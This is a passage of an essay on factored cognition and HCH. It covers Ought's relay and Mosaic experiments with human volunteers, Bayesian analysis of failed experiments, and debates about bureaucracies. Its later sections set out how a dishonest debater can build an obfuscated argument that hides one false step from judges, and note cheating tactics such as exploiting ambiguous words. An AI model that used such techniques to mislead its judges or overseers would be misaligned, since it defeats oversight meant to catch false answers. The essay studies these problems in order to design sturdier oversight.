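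Copies still have to explain things to each other. Before anyone had played the relay, Shah wrote that explaining something is hard even between two copies of himself when only one of them knows the answer, and far harder between different people. The relay player's comparison with returning to an old project supports this, since people struggle even with their own notes. Replacing strangers with copies would probably remove some of the difficulty of a handover, but nobody has measured how much.

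### When practice gives away the context

Most of the differences so far suggest that experiments with beginners underestimate HCH. But practice can also make a tree look better than it is, because workers learn things they weren't supposed to know.

In a properly divided physics problem, the person who answers a subquestion doesn't need to know that the problem is about physics. But Mosaic participants usually knew that their subquestions came from an SAT reading test. A worker who receives "What happens in the paragraph where the clock appears?" can guess that the original question is why the author mentions the clock, and she will guess better the more SAT questions she has seen. She can then include a hint in her answer.

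Ought predicted that its participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably, but noted that even their progress so far had taken "iteration on this specific problem". The participants may have been learning how to split questions or how SAT questions work, and the sessions can't show which.

Workers can also pick up context about a particular question, as some claim-tree judges may have done by rating several steps of the same tree. Someone who has rated the subclaim about Chinese Communism may remember its quotations when she later judges whether the four subclaims support the root claim. Ought tried to schedule people to avoid this, and never showed anyone both the depth-1 and depth-2 versions. Otherwise it relied on people to report any influence from earlier steps, which they don't always notice.

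A larger pool of workers would reduce the problem, but it conflicts with wanting a small, experienced team. At 7.5 ratings per step, a depth-5 tree with 150 steps needs about 1,100 ratings. If each person may rate only one step, the tree needs about 1,100 people, who all have to learn the rules. Ought had a little over 60 participants in October 2019, so each would have had to rate about 19 steps.

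Real people can't keep the skill they gained from earlier work while forgetting everything else about it. HCH avoids this conflict because a copy of Hugh can have a year of practice and no memory of any other node.

Context can also reach the workers through their manual. Saunders described an extreme case in which a team of safety researchers writes down 100 million possible questions, each with subquestions and simple code to combine the answers. The "human" at each node then looks up what to do. A less extreme version is a manual that hired workers study and apply. Such a tree might be useful, but its success would depend heavily on how much its designers had worked out beforehand. If the designers had already worked out how to answer the test questions, the workers would only be reproducing the designers' work.

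Workers can legitimately use some prior knowledge. If Hugh is a trained engineer, his training is part of H, and every copy can use it. Training becomes a problem when an experimenter trains and tests people on album reviews, then draws conclusions about questions nobody can train for. Experimenters should decide in advance what H is supposed to know and choose test questions that go beyond it.

### Measuring what people learn

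To separate these effects, an experimenter could follow the same people for several weeks. Each week she picks new problems at random and gives each one both to a person working alone and to a tree of other people. Everyone takes turns in both roles, and nobody sees a problem twice. The time limits for solo workers and for trees, the software, and the rules stay the same from week to week.

Ought's seven Mosaic sessions, held about once a week, can't serve as a learning curve of this kind. Stuhlmüller said that the experiments had changed a lot from week to week, so if scores had improved, changes to the software might have been the cause.

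After eight weeks, the experimenter switches to a new subject, for example from film reviews to rental contracts. The table gives invented results.

| Problems solved | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 9, new subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 40% | 52% | 60% | 42% |
| In a tree | 10% | 32% | 50% | 32% |

People working alone improve by 20 points over the eight weeks, presumably because they get better at film reviews. The trees improve by 40 points. If knowing more about film reviews helps both equally, the other 20 points come from learning to split questions, write for strangers and follow the rules. But this knowledge could help more in a tree, where it makes up for missing context.

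Both scores fall when the subject changes in week 9, but the trees are still only 10 points behind the solo workers, compared with the original gap of 30. This suggests that people kept what they had learned about working in a tree. If the trees' score had fallen to 12 per cent, most of their extra improvement would have been specific to film reviews.

Researchers could add a third condition to estimate how much of the loss in performance comes from working with strangers. In it, one person works on a problem in ten-minute turns, several days apart, with only her own notes. She resembles a chain of copies more closely than a group of strangers does, although she will remember some of the problem. Giving her dozens of other problems between turns would make her memory less useful.

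Ought probably had enough labour available to run the main comparison. Fifty SAT questions a week would take 100 hours at two hours per question, a rate in line with its estimate for Mosaic, and its participants were working more than that by October 2019. Weekly results would still be noisy, because a score near 50 per cent on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points. The experimenter should therefore compare the first four weeks with the last four instead of relying on single weeks, which would cut the margin to about 7 points.

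### What a plateau would mean

Suppose the experimenter continues with film reviews instead, and from week 8 to week 16 the trees stay at 50 per cent and the solo workers at 60 per cent. She could then stop attributing the trees' failures to inexperience, at least for these people, and more practice of the same kind probably wouldn't help much.

If the workers' scores plateau, the experimenter still wouldn't know whether they had reached the limit of what splitting can do. The protocol might be poor, or the workers might have too little time for each node. She could test a new protocol on half the trees and keep the old one for the rest, then do the same with a larger time budget. If either change raises the score, the plateau was partly due to the old setup. If neither does, she has evidence against both explanations, but many other protocols remain untested.

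An experimenter should also look at which problems the trees fail to solve. If people working alone fail the same ones, the problems may be too hard for this group, and dividing them may not have caused the failures. Problems that people reliably solve alone but trees don't are better evidence that dividing problems hurts performance.

A plateau after 16 weeks also does not show what someone with much more practice could do. Giving 60 people 33 hours of training each takes 1,980 hours, which is more than a full working year for one person. HCH needs only one trained person, so H could train for that whole year. An experimenter could get closer to this by training three or four people for a year and running small trees with them, but each person would then see a large part of every tree.

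## Does a failed experiment count against the factored cognition hypothesis?

A decomposition experiment may fail because nobody can divide up the kind of thinking the task requires, or because the workers had too little time, too little practice or a bad protocol. Critics of HCH tend to choose the first explanation, and supporters one of the others. The failure is consistent with all of them, so how much it should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was under each.

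A failure is evidence against the factored cognition hypothesis only so far as it was more likely if the hypothesis is false than if it is true. Suppose an observer gives the hypothesis a probability p before an experiment. The experiment would fail with probability a if the hypothesis is true and b if it is false. After a failure, her belief should be

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose p is 30 per cent and beginners get ten minutes each on a very hard puzzle. They will probably fail even if people can divide hard thinking, so let a be 0.95. If people can't divide it, failure is nearly certain, so let b be 0.99. The formula gives 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.693), or about 29 per cent, so the failure barely changes the observer's estimate.

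Now suppose trained workers follow a tested protocol on a task where supporters of the hypothesis expect them to succeed more often than not. If a is 0.40 and b is still 0.99, a failure lowers her belief to about 15 per cent.

| | Beginners, very hard puzzle | Trained workers, easier task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure if the hypothesis is true | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Chance of failure if it is false | 0.99 | 0.99 |
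| Belief after a failure | 29% | 15% |
| Belief after a success | 68% | 96% |

The second experiment looks better in every way only if b is 0.99, which is probably too high. On an easier task, one gifted worker might find the whole answer alone, and the group would succeed even if the hypothesis is false. If b were 0.80, a failure would still lower belief to 18 per cent, but a success would raise it only to 56 per cent. An experimenter who makes the task easier so that failures count for more also has to prevent one person from solving it alone.

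### Why repeated failures add so little

Suppose the easier experiment fails three times. If the people, software and protocol were different each time, so that the failures were independent, belief would fall from 30 per cent to 15, then 7, then 3.

Research groups rarely change everything between experiments. Suppose that, if the hypothesis is true, there is a 30 per cent chance that the group's setup is hopeless and every experiment with it fails. Otherwise, each experiment has a one in seven chance of failing. The chance that the first experiment fails is still 0.3 + 0.7/7, or 0.40, but later failures are now much weaker evidence against the hypothesis.

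| Belief after | One failure | Two failures | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people and tools each time | 15% | 7% | 3% |
| The same people and tools | 15% | 12% | 12% |

If the hypothesis is true, three failures in a row make it 99 per cent likely that the setup could not have worked. The group would learn almost nothing from a fourth run and should change the setup instead.

Relay's 36 unsolved puzzles are much closer to the bottom row than the top one. The attempts shared the ten-minute turns, the notes document and a small group of players who did much of the work. Mosaic was a more independent test, since it had new software and a real tree. But both projects drew participants from OpenAI, so some people may have taken part in both, and neither project gave participants long to learn.

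### What Shah expected before the first game

The values of a and b are matters of opinion and are easy to adjust once the result is in. A supporter who thought success likely can decide afterwards that the test was always too hard. Predictions made beforehand are therefore especially useful, and Rohin Shah made one about Relay.

Buck Shlegeris, who came up with the game, had suggested a Project Euler puzzle about cubes. The number 41,063,625 is 345 cubed, and its digits can be rearranged to make two other cubes, 56,623,104 and 66,430,125. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes. Shlegeris didn't know how to do this, but was 75 per cent confident he could solve it in five hours.

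Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would alone. If he also needed about five hours, the relay would need over 250 hours, or more than 1,500 players working ten minutes each. His intuition was that the relay would never solve the puzzle unless it reached an expert who could solve it directly in under ten minutes. He added that this intuition wrongly ignored the clever strategies players might develop, though he thought those would take a long time to appear.

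Years later, Shah quoted this comment to show that Relay's result hadn't surprised him. He was more hopeful about HCH than Wentworth was, so his prediction is decent evidence that a supporter could expect failure without making excuses for it.

However, Shah's figures were for a much harder puzzle than the ones Ought used, and Ought's would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes. Shah thought a 45-minute problem seemed "much more doable" and was quite unsure how large the slowdown would be. He suggested that the fifth player might ignore the earlier notes and work out the answer, and a participant later told Wentworth that something close to this had happened. Shah predicted how relays would go wrong rather better than he predicted the score. If most of the chains had been long enough, someone with his views should have found 4 out of 40 mildly disappointing on puzzles of this length.

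Shah also said afterwards that he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns, but he couldn't find an earlier record of saying so. His remark is a weak defence of the hypothesis against Relay, but it is more useful as a prediction about an experiment that nobody has run.

### Wentworth's case from ordinary firms

John Wentworth also expected Ought to fail, but he saw the failure as consistent with a large body of evidence that people divide problems badly. He argued this in a 2022 post about problem factorization, which he labelled a rant. He warned that it was intentionally one-sided and that his considered opinions are usually kinder.

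He says he asked Christiano in the summer of 2019 what the fallback plan was for when the Ought experiments "inevitably fail completely". Christiano's answer was, roughly, to return to more foundational research.

Some details of Wentworth's account don't match other records. He recalls, though he isn't sure, that relay players had five minutes each, but according to the official write-up they had ten. This matters a little because we learn less from a failure when turns are shorter. He also remembers the experiment as still to come in the summer of 2019, but the relay games ended in November 2018. He may have been thinking of one of Ought's later experiments, or he may have predicted an existing result that he hadn't heard about. Either would count as a prediction, but Shah's is better documented.

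Wentworth's argument doesn't depend on Relay, though. He thinks most people in bureaucracies are decent and honestly trying to help, but that bureaucracies still work badly because good coordination and good interfaces between groups' work are scarce. He guesses that anyone who has done thinking work at a company with more than a dozen people already knows this.

One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what she wants but not the law, while the lawyer knows the law but not what she wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would write a much better one. People have had good economic reasons to solve this sort of problem for centuries, but he sees no good general solution.

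He accepts that people can divide some problems, and gives assembly lines as proof. But to solve alignment with a tree, people would have to split it into a huge number of subproblems. If there were even one they couldn't split without missing some crucial consideration, that might be enough to ruin the answer.

Dividing up problems is in some ways easier in a firm than in HCH. Employees can spend months on a project, they know what it is for, and they can ask their colleagues questions. If people divide problems badly even under those conditions, that is a bad sign for a tree of strangers with fifteen minutes each.

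But firms also resemble the experimenter who keeps repeating the same setup, because nearly all of them employ people with different interests and have to pay for every hour of work. HCH has neither feature, so if either is the reason firms divide problems badly, a million firms provide little more evidence about HCH than one does.

Firms also sometimes succeed. One commenter replied that groups regularly accomplish things no individual could, and that nearly all the most valuable start-ups have more than 100 employees. Wentworth answered that 100 people can obviously get more done in a month than one person, but that the question is whether they can do it without anyone taking on a very large part of the work. This is the right question for HCH, but we can't answer it from revenue and headcount. The same commenter wondered whether big companies, by definition, work on problems that people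 can divide, since otherwise they would have no reason to hire. If so, their successes are weak evidence that other problems can be divided.

Another commenter offered what he called a "crackpot quantitative model", based on a handful of mostly programming projects, in which a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so 100 people produce ten times as much as one. The team would need ten times as much labor per unit of output as one person, which is a large overhead but would hardly show that the work can't be divided.

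### Would a tree of copies have the same problems?

In reply to Wentworth, Shah listed differences between HCH-like schemes and real bureaucracies. One is that people in a typical bureaucracy don't seem to share its goals. Wentworth asked why simulated people, or an AI system that imitates people, would be any better. Shah said he was imagining an AI system trained to do the task at roughly human level, without people's other desires. He thought that even copies with human desires would have less politics, because they would be identical.

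Wei Dai, who writes about alignment and is fairly sceptical of HCH, made the same point with an argument from economics. Economic theories of why firms exist and where markets become inefficient depend on people having different interests. Without that assumption, he argued, most of the inefficiencies would disappear from the models, and it would be hard to explain why large firms exist.

Wentworth had read some of the same research and disagreed. He thought prices are useful even to people who share a goal, because they can use them to see how much a resource is worth elsewhere. Another commenter supported him with a story about a shared house early in the pandemic. The residents often spent hours a week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked but had to pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. This took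 far less negotiation, even though they had already trusted each other to be honest.

Wei Dai didn't dispute that finding out such costs takes work. But he thought the extra work might not matter much in HCH, which has unlimited free labour, whereas conflicting interests might cause a different kind of problem. He wanted to know why shared goals and unlimited free labour together would not be enough.

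Wentworth answered the part about goals from his experience at start-ups of about 20 people, which had many coordination problems even though nearly everyone wanted the company to succeed. He also thought that people hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, so copies of a person would do it too.

On labour, he argued that if extra coordinators helped much, organisations would already spend a large share of their budgets on them, and most don't. He noted, however, that managers usually do the hiring and may avoid coordinators who would compete with them for influence. Good coordinators are also extremely expensive, so he gave some weight to the idea that cheap ones would help.

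His start-ups are fair evidence that shared goals aren't enough by themselves. But they had to pay their staff, so they don't show what shared goals and free labour would achieve together, and no real organisation can. Wei Dai's question therefore remains open for the limit claim, which allows a tree of any size. The lack of evidence about free labour is less of a defence for the affordability claim, where somebody has to pay for the labour or train a model to replace it.

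Shah's list also included the effort of teaching a protocol, which Wentworth agreed with, and the attention that large organisations attract. Governments and the public impose rules on big bureaucracies that small teams can ignore, and Shah didn't expect this to happen to an alignment scheme. Another commenter suggested that safety measures could act like such rules, for example by requiring every worker to keep her reasoning transparent. Shah was unsure about that example.

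The largest difference is size. If each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Shah expected the approximation to be relatively bad, but thought that a tree this large could use strategies no human organisation could try. In a separate discussion he mentioned brute force, which here would include trying enormous numbers of ways to split a question.

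Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Anyone who expects this trend to reverse at some enormous size needs a specific reason, because people could say that any trend might reverse.

Shah largely accepted this. He agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if a small tree of people with fifteen minutes each does at least slightly better than one person with fifteen minutes, a medium tree does better than a small one, and a large tree does better still. He expected this to hold because of the other differences on his list, and because he thought small real-world teams beat individuals.

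Wentworth seems right that a huge number of agents does not by itself prove that HCH would work. A tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers who each lose a little of the meaning could easily perform worse than a tree of ten.

Both men also imagined teams of their own copies. Shah thought that many Rohins would do far better than one if they had time to learn a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth thought a small team of Johns would do far better than he does alone, but that a large group would manage mainly by using few of its members. He pictured the Johns in a larger society forming small teams that worked in person, and he thought most of them would refuse to take part if placed in HCH itself. He also warned that most people probably believe a bureaucracy of their own copies would avoid the usual problems, and that most of them are probably wrong.

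### How much did Relay settle?

Ben Goldhaber, who ran the relay games, thought they showed little about the larger scientific question. The groups found the puzzles hard, and he couldn't tell whether the cause was the choice of puzzles, the players or the software. He had hoped the games would show what to study next. If groups had found the puzzles easy, for example, Ought might have held competitions between teams. In their write-up, Goldhaber and Owain Evans claim only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient at these puzzles than the usual way of working.

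This is a reasonable judgement, since Goldhaber had at least three explanations for the result that don't involve the hypothesis. But the result still counts a little against the hypothesis. If the relays had solved 30 of the 40 puzzles, supporters of HCH would surely have taken that as evidence for it. If a success would raise their confidence, a failure has to lower it at least slightly. The drop is small when success was unlikely, as it was in the first experiment in the table.

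### Could any failure refute the hypothesis?

Ought may have chosen such experiments on purpose. In a comment on Harth's *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (2020), a reader who knew the project described its approach as trying things that, "if successful, would allow us to build a safety story", rather than things whose failure would show that factored cognition can't work. He said this explained Ought's interest in very demanding tasks, such as solving the hardest exercise in a textbook.

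The reader was almost certainly Shah. His comments there include a draft summary for the Alignment Newsletter, which Shah started and mostly writes, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page. He was describing Ought from outside and from memory, so this isn't Ought's own account of its reasons.

In the same exchange, Shah agreed that iterated amplification could work even if nobody managed such a demonstration with people who had limited time and hadn't read the book. He didn't expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises without tricks such as automating some of the splitting of questions or reusing stored answers.

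The hypothesis can seem unfalsifiable. If a small tree fails, a supporter can say that it was too small or that the workers needed more training, and she can say the same if a bigger tree of trained workers fails.

The supporter's view of failure also limits what she can claim about success. If she thinks a failure was equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, then a success was also equally likely either way, and she can't count it as support. To say that failure means almost nothing while success would mean a lot, she has to admit that success is unlikely even if the hypothesis is true. That position is coherent, but it gives people little reason to fund the experiment unless a success would be very valuable.

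Very hard tests can also refute the hypothesis in principle, but only slowly. If a test fails 95 per cent of the time when the hypothesis is true and 99 per cent of the time when it is false, an observer who starts at 30 per cent needs 51 independent failures before her belief in the hypothesis drops below 5 per cent. If the first rate were 40 per cent, she would need three. Ought ran four experiments with people, which weren't independent and didn't all fail, so we shouldn't expect them to have settled the matter through repeated failure.

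An experimenter can also turn the excuses into predictions. If relay players failed because ten minutes was too short, for example, they should do clearly better with 30. Each time such a prediction fails, a supporter has fewer explanations left, and a further failure should lower her belief in the hypothesis by more than the first one did. This works only if she commits to the prediction beforehand, because otherwise she can always think of another change that nobody has tried.

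Shah's condition about size is a good candidate for testing. His argument needs each larger tree to do at least slightly better than the one before, so he can't excuse flat results at small depths by saying that the pieces were still too large, as some defenders of HCH could. An experimenter could therefore compare one person who has fifteen minutes with small trees of people who have fifteen minutes each.

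The bar is low, since the tree gets many times as much labour as the individual. If well-trained people with a good protocol couldn't clear it, Shah would lose his stated reason for expecting a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ agents to do well. Failure by untrained strangers would hurt his case much less, because he expected the improvement to come partly from copies who all know the same protocol.

Nobody has run this comparison properly. Relay's four successes aren't a substitute for it, because one strong player may have solved most of those puzzles alone.

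Supporters of iterated amplification also predict, independently of any results with human volunteers, that each round of training should produce a better model than the last. If the improvement stopped after a few rounds, that would count against the scheme regardless of Relay's results, though researchers would still have to work out whether the training or the decomposition had caused the problem.

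### Which claim does a failure hurt?

The factored cognition hypothesis contains the limit claim, the affordability claim and the trust claim, and a single failed experiment can affect them very differently. Suppose the trained workers from the earlier example fail at their easier task, within a budget someone could pay. Before the experiment, an observer considered three possibilities. The numbers are invented.

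| Possibility | Before | Chance of failure | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tree of affordable size works | 30% | 0.40 | 15% |
| Only a far larger tree works | 20% | 0.98 | 24% |
| No tree works | 50% | 0.99 | 61% |

Her belief in the affordability claim falls from 30 to 15 per cent. Her belief in the limit claim, which is true in the first two rows, falls from 50 to 39 per cent. All of that second fall comes from the first row, because the second row, in which only a far larger tree works, has become slightly more likely.

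Before the experiment, the observer thought it two and a half times as likely that no tree works as that only a far larger tree works. The ratio is almost the same afterwards, so the failure barely helps her decide between the two. A supporter of HCH who believes that enormous trees succeed where small ones fail still needs the separate argument that Wentworth asked for.

With Relay's beginners and short turns, the failure rate in the first row would have been perhaps 0.95, and none of the three figures would have moved by more than a point. On these assumptions, Relay should barely change someone's view of the limit claim.

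A failed experiment counts more against the affordability claim, but how much depends on how the tree failed. Ought's tree that ran for two months without an answer is a bad sign for anyone who plans to hire a large workforce. It is much weaker evidence against using trained models, because a model doesn't have to wait for dozens of assignments to come back. But if a tree finishes and gives a bad answer, training won't help, because a model that imitates the tree perfectly will give the same bad answer, even if it does so faster and more cheaply.

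Ought stopped having trees produce answers, partly because the trees had to be so large. This was a judgement about how much work the method required, made by the people who had seen the most trees fail, and it probably deserves more weight than the relay score.

A tree counts against the trust claim if it gives a false answer, but not if it gives none. The depth-2 claim trees accepted one false claim, which strictly refutes the trust claim for the strategy used.

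A false answer that gets past an early strategy is only weak evidence against the claim that a completely reliable strategy exists, because early strategies would probably let some false answers through even if the claim were true. It would be much stronger evidence if a false answer kept getting through after people had repeatedly redesigned the strategy to stop it. Experiments in which trees mostly fail to answer don't support the trust claim, because a tree has to give an answer before anyone can check whether that answer is corrupted.

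## Can a small experiment reveal a limit that no larger tree would remove?

The reason a small tree failed can sometimes show whether a far larger tree would work, though its success rate can't. Adding a level makes the pieces smaller, which helps if workers at depth 2 failed because their pieces were too big, but it makes things worse if the cause of the failure recurs at every level. An experimenter who finds out how a tree went wrong can therefore work out what the same fault would do at depth 10 without building a tree that deep. She may find that it affects every tree, only trees small enough to build in practice, or only trees that follow one set of rules.

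### Evidence spread through a whole review

Judges in the claim-tree study accepted the false claim that a film features high-school activists, because the reviewer had called the activists "kids" and "brats". In the general pattern Ought described, the probability of the claim is above 0.6 given only the quotation, but below 0.1 given the whole review. Sometimes a 300-character quotation would have corrected the false impression, but the limit was 200. In other cases, the text needed to correct it was spread through a review of about 5,000 characters.

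Suppose the odds that the activists are at high school start at 3 to 2 in favour, a probability of 60 per cent. The review contains four separate hints that they are adults, and each hint halves the odds. All four hints together reduce the probability to about 9 per cent, but a rebuttal with room for only one hint reduces it to 43 per cent. The judge is then unsure about a claim that anyone who had read the review would reject.

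A bigger tree could fix this. A review of 5,000 characters splits into 25 passages of 200 characters. The worker at the top asks five others, each of whom asks five more to read one passage each and report anything about the activists' ages. This takes 31 tasks, and the four hints come back as four short sentences that one person can read together.

But a depth-2 tree could fix it too if the second expert were allowed to make claims, as Ought suggested. That expert could then write "the activists are adults" and list the hints underneath. So the activists example shows a limit of one interface, in which rebuttals have to be quotations. Adding levels without changing that rule might make things worse, because the first expert could split a false claim into more plausible steps while the second could still answer only with short quotations.

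Ought also expected that deeper trees would lead judges to accept some of the true claims they had rejected. For example, a reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without calling it that. A paragraph in another review describes how a decent woman called Ruth puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. No single sentence reveals much about whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable.

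These cases are harder than the one about the activists because the meaning of one hint may depend on another. If a reviewer is being ironic, a remark 3,000 characters earlier can reverse the meaning of a passage of praise. A worker who sees only the praise has no reason to doubt it. The tree could have workers compare passages, but 25 passages make 300 pairs, 2,300 sets of three and 12,650 sets of four, so the number of comparisons rises quickly if the tone depends on many passages at once.

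Even so, this can't be a limit on every tree, at least for film reviews. Language models can judge the tone of a review, and a large enough tree of people can carry out the steps of a model, as it can for any other program. But a small model with eight billion parameters performs roughly 20 trillion arithmetic operations to read 5,000 characters. If each piece of work covered a hundred operations, the tree would need 200 billion pieces.

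We don't yet know whether people can pass information about a passage's tone up a tree with a reasonable amount of work. An experimenter could give judges the same claims about tone at depths 2 and 3, with and without permission to describe the passage's mood in their own words. If the descriptions help at depth 2, the interface that didn't allow them was at fault, but if only the extra level helps, the tree was too small.

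She would need clearer claims than Ought had. Ought thought that three of the nine false claims its judges accepted weren't necessarily false, and that five of the twelve true claims they rejected weren't clearly true. Some of these errors may therefore have had little to do with splitting up the evidence.

### Parts that depend on each other

An abstraction is a simplified description that lets people use something without knowing how it works. It leaks when a detail it leaves out matters. For example, "Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac" is a useful rule until a program opens a file, because the two systems write file locations differently. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who has worked on many engineering teams, is sceptical of factored cognition because he thinks all abstractions leak.

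Byrnes accepts that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could alone. In his experience, though, they have to explain things to each other constantly, until they all understand much of the same material. In his last job he often worked on the algorithms, the choice of lasers and chips, and the users' requirements for the same project, even though he wasn't the best person for each. Sometimes the best way to solve a problem with a laser was to change the algorithm, which is hard to see without knowing about both. He expects that a project would collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

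He also compares understanding to a meeting where people sit quietly and speak up only when someone suggests an idea they tried last week. In factored cognition, each person presents a report and leaves, so they aren't there when something they know becomes relevant.

Part of this problem would be smaller in HCH, because every copy of Hugh has the same general knowledge. If he knows to be careful with file locations, every copy does too. The copies lack only the facts that other branches have about the problem at hand. When Hugh forgot to mention his car's new clutch, the copy below him reported a single figure of £800 for repairs. If the copy had written "£600 for a clutch and £200 for suspension", Hugh would probably have noticed the mistake. With more detailed reports, Hugh would catch more mistakes like this, but the reports would take longer to write and read.

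The damage in a large tree depends on how fast the number of leaks grows with the number of parts. Suppose any two parts of a design have a 1 per cent chance of affecting each other in a way that neither part's description mentions. A design with m parts has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of leaks is 0.45 with 10 parts and 49.5 with 100. But if each part can affect only four neighbours, just 2m pairs can leak, and the expected number rises from 0.2 to 2.

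In his work on factored cognition, Rafael Harth judges a split by how much complexity it hides. In his example of a favourable case, a 900,000-line program divides into three parts connected by simple specifications, so each team's job is only slightly harder than writing a separate 300,000-line program. He notes that real splits are rarely this good, and that finding the split is part of the work. He told Byrnes that he had reached similar conclusions, but that a problem isn't necessarily unsolvable.

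Online crowd work provides some evidence about what happens when a job is split poorly. Organisers usually divide the job into small tasks in advance, an arrangement called a workflow. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) studied 22 workers in six teams that used workflows for web development. The workflows helped the teams coordinate, but often made it harder to build what they intended.

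A defender of HCH can reply that nobody has to fix its workflow in advance. If a copy reports that no affordable laser is accurate enough, Hugh can ask whether a different algorithm would need less accuracy, and divide the problem again. Chilton's 2016 dissertation, *Adaptive Crowd Algorithms for Open-Ended Problems*, describes a version of this in which real workers each see only part of a problem and propose part of a solution, and the algorithm keeps testing solutions until one meets the goal. So people with little context can take part in a process that revises itself, although here the algorithm's designer planned how it would do so.

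Revision can add a lot of work, however. Suppose that each time a worker gets her answers back, there is a 20 per cent chance she has to discard them and ask a new set of questions. She needs 1.25 rounds on average, and so does every worker below her who asks questions. At depth 10 this multiplies the work at the bottom by 1.25¹⁰, or about 9. If the chance is 50 per cent, the work grows by a factor of 1,024.

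Revision also helps only if someone notices the leak. The tree could look for leaks by asking, for each pair of parts, whether either affects the other. With 100 parts, that is 4,950 questions, many of which would need subtrees of their own. A large enough tree can ask them all, so leaks refute the limit claim only if some of them are impossible to recognise in a series of short sessions. Byrnes's experience doesn't show that such leaks exist, because his teams could talk to each other and had no reason to try finding leaks through short sessions.

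His experience is better evidence against trees of practical size, since engineers with limited time choose overlapping understanding over narrow reports. The trouble with workflows comes from planning the tasks in advance, so it is a limit of one interface. An experimenter could learn more by giving small trees designs with 5, 10 and 20 parts and counting how often a worker needed a fact from another branch. If the count roughly quadruples each time the number of parts doubles, large designs will take a great deal of work. If it only doubles, Harth's favourable case is more plausible.

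### A long argument with one false step

The third possible limit came from debate experiments. In Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020), people argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

Dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters used an ambiguous word and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The new rules let the opponent question a teammate of the debater who used the word, and this teammate had seen the debate only up to the point where the word appeared. These tactics exploited faults in particular interfaces. But Barnes and Christiano had no fix for the obfuscated argument, a long argument that both debaters know contains a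 mistake that neither can find.

For example, a quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime, without finding its factors. Suppose a liar claims that a number that fails this test is prime. She divides the possible factors into four ranges and says that none contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these four statements is false, but he would have to start factoring the number to say which, and that may be impossibly slow. If he picks a range, the liar divides it into four smaller ranges.

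Judges might learn to distrust this particular argument, as Barnes and Christiano point out, because it looks so different from an honest one. They also give a general recipe. Suppose F is false, and the liar wants to defend it. She chooses a statement A that both debaters think is 50 per cent likely to be true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is wrong. If A is false, the first is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. Neither debater knows whether A is true, so neither knows which claim is wrong.

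The liar can defend each claim in the same way. To support A, she chooses another even bet, B, and makes two more claims:

1. If B is true, then A is true.
2. If "B implies A" is true, then A is true.

In logic, "X implies Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. So if A is true, both of the new claims are true. If A is false, the first is false when B is true, and the second is false when B is false. Again, at most one claim is false, and the debaters can't tell which. After ten levels the argument has 1,024 claims at the bottom, and exactly one is false.

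Real debaters used a less formal method, choosing subclaims that sounded sensible, would probably be true if their answer was right, and had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong. After enough such steps, either they were defending something true or they had assumed enough false things to support almost any answer. Barnes and Christiano thought this method was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

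An honest argument can also have 1,024 steps, and a liar can say that one of them must be wrong. A judge who checks 100 random claims in the false argument has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding the bad one, so she will usually see 100 sound claims, as she would in the honest argument. In Barnes and Christiano's examples of honest physics arguments, judges often had to be at least 99 per cent confident in a single statement to favour the right side. Ought's film-review judges disagreed far too widely about each step for that level of confidence.

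The honest debater can't always avoid this by giving a short argument. An expert may know the answer from years of experience with similar problems, and an argument that a beginner can check may be enormously longer than the expert's reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI systems, whose short computations may become impossibly long when put in a form that people can judge.

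Factored evaluation can still reject the false argument if reliable workers check all 1,024 claims, so obfuscation isn't a limit on every tree. But it makes shortcuts fail when, as in Most Interesting Branch, the honest expert has to steer the judges towards the mistake. If she has to guess at each of ten splits, she reaches the false claim one time in 1,024. This difficulty doesn't arise in Harth's proof that honesty can win, because his debaters have unlimited ability.

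Iterated amplification has a similar problem even though nobody in the tree is trying to lie. A copy of Hugh might divide a question into parts that the trained model can't answer reliably. In a reply to a comment on *Debate update*, one of its writers explained that we can't always tell such a tree from a good one without expanding it fully. Barnes and Christiano called this a possible "quantitative limitation". People might be able to trust arguments too large for one person to understand, but only if the arguments are small compared with the computation used in training.

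The human evidence covers only physics, and Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Some of the mistakes may have been easier to find than the debaters thought. But the logical recipe doesn't depend on those debates, and it works at any depth. The experiment was useful mainly for showing that ordinary people could produce something similar in plain English.

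### Making the other side find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the honest debater no longer has to locate the flaw. One AI system, Alice, divides a claim into subclaims. Another, Bob, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues with that subclaim. Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong. At the bottom level of the debate, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

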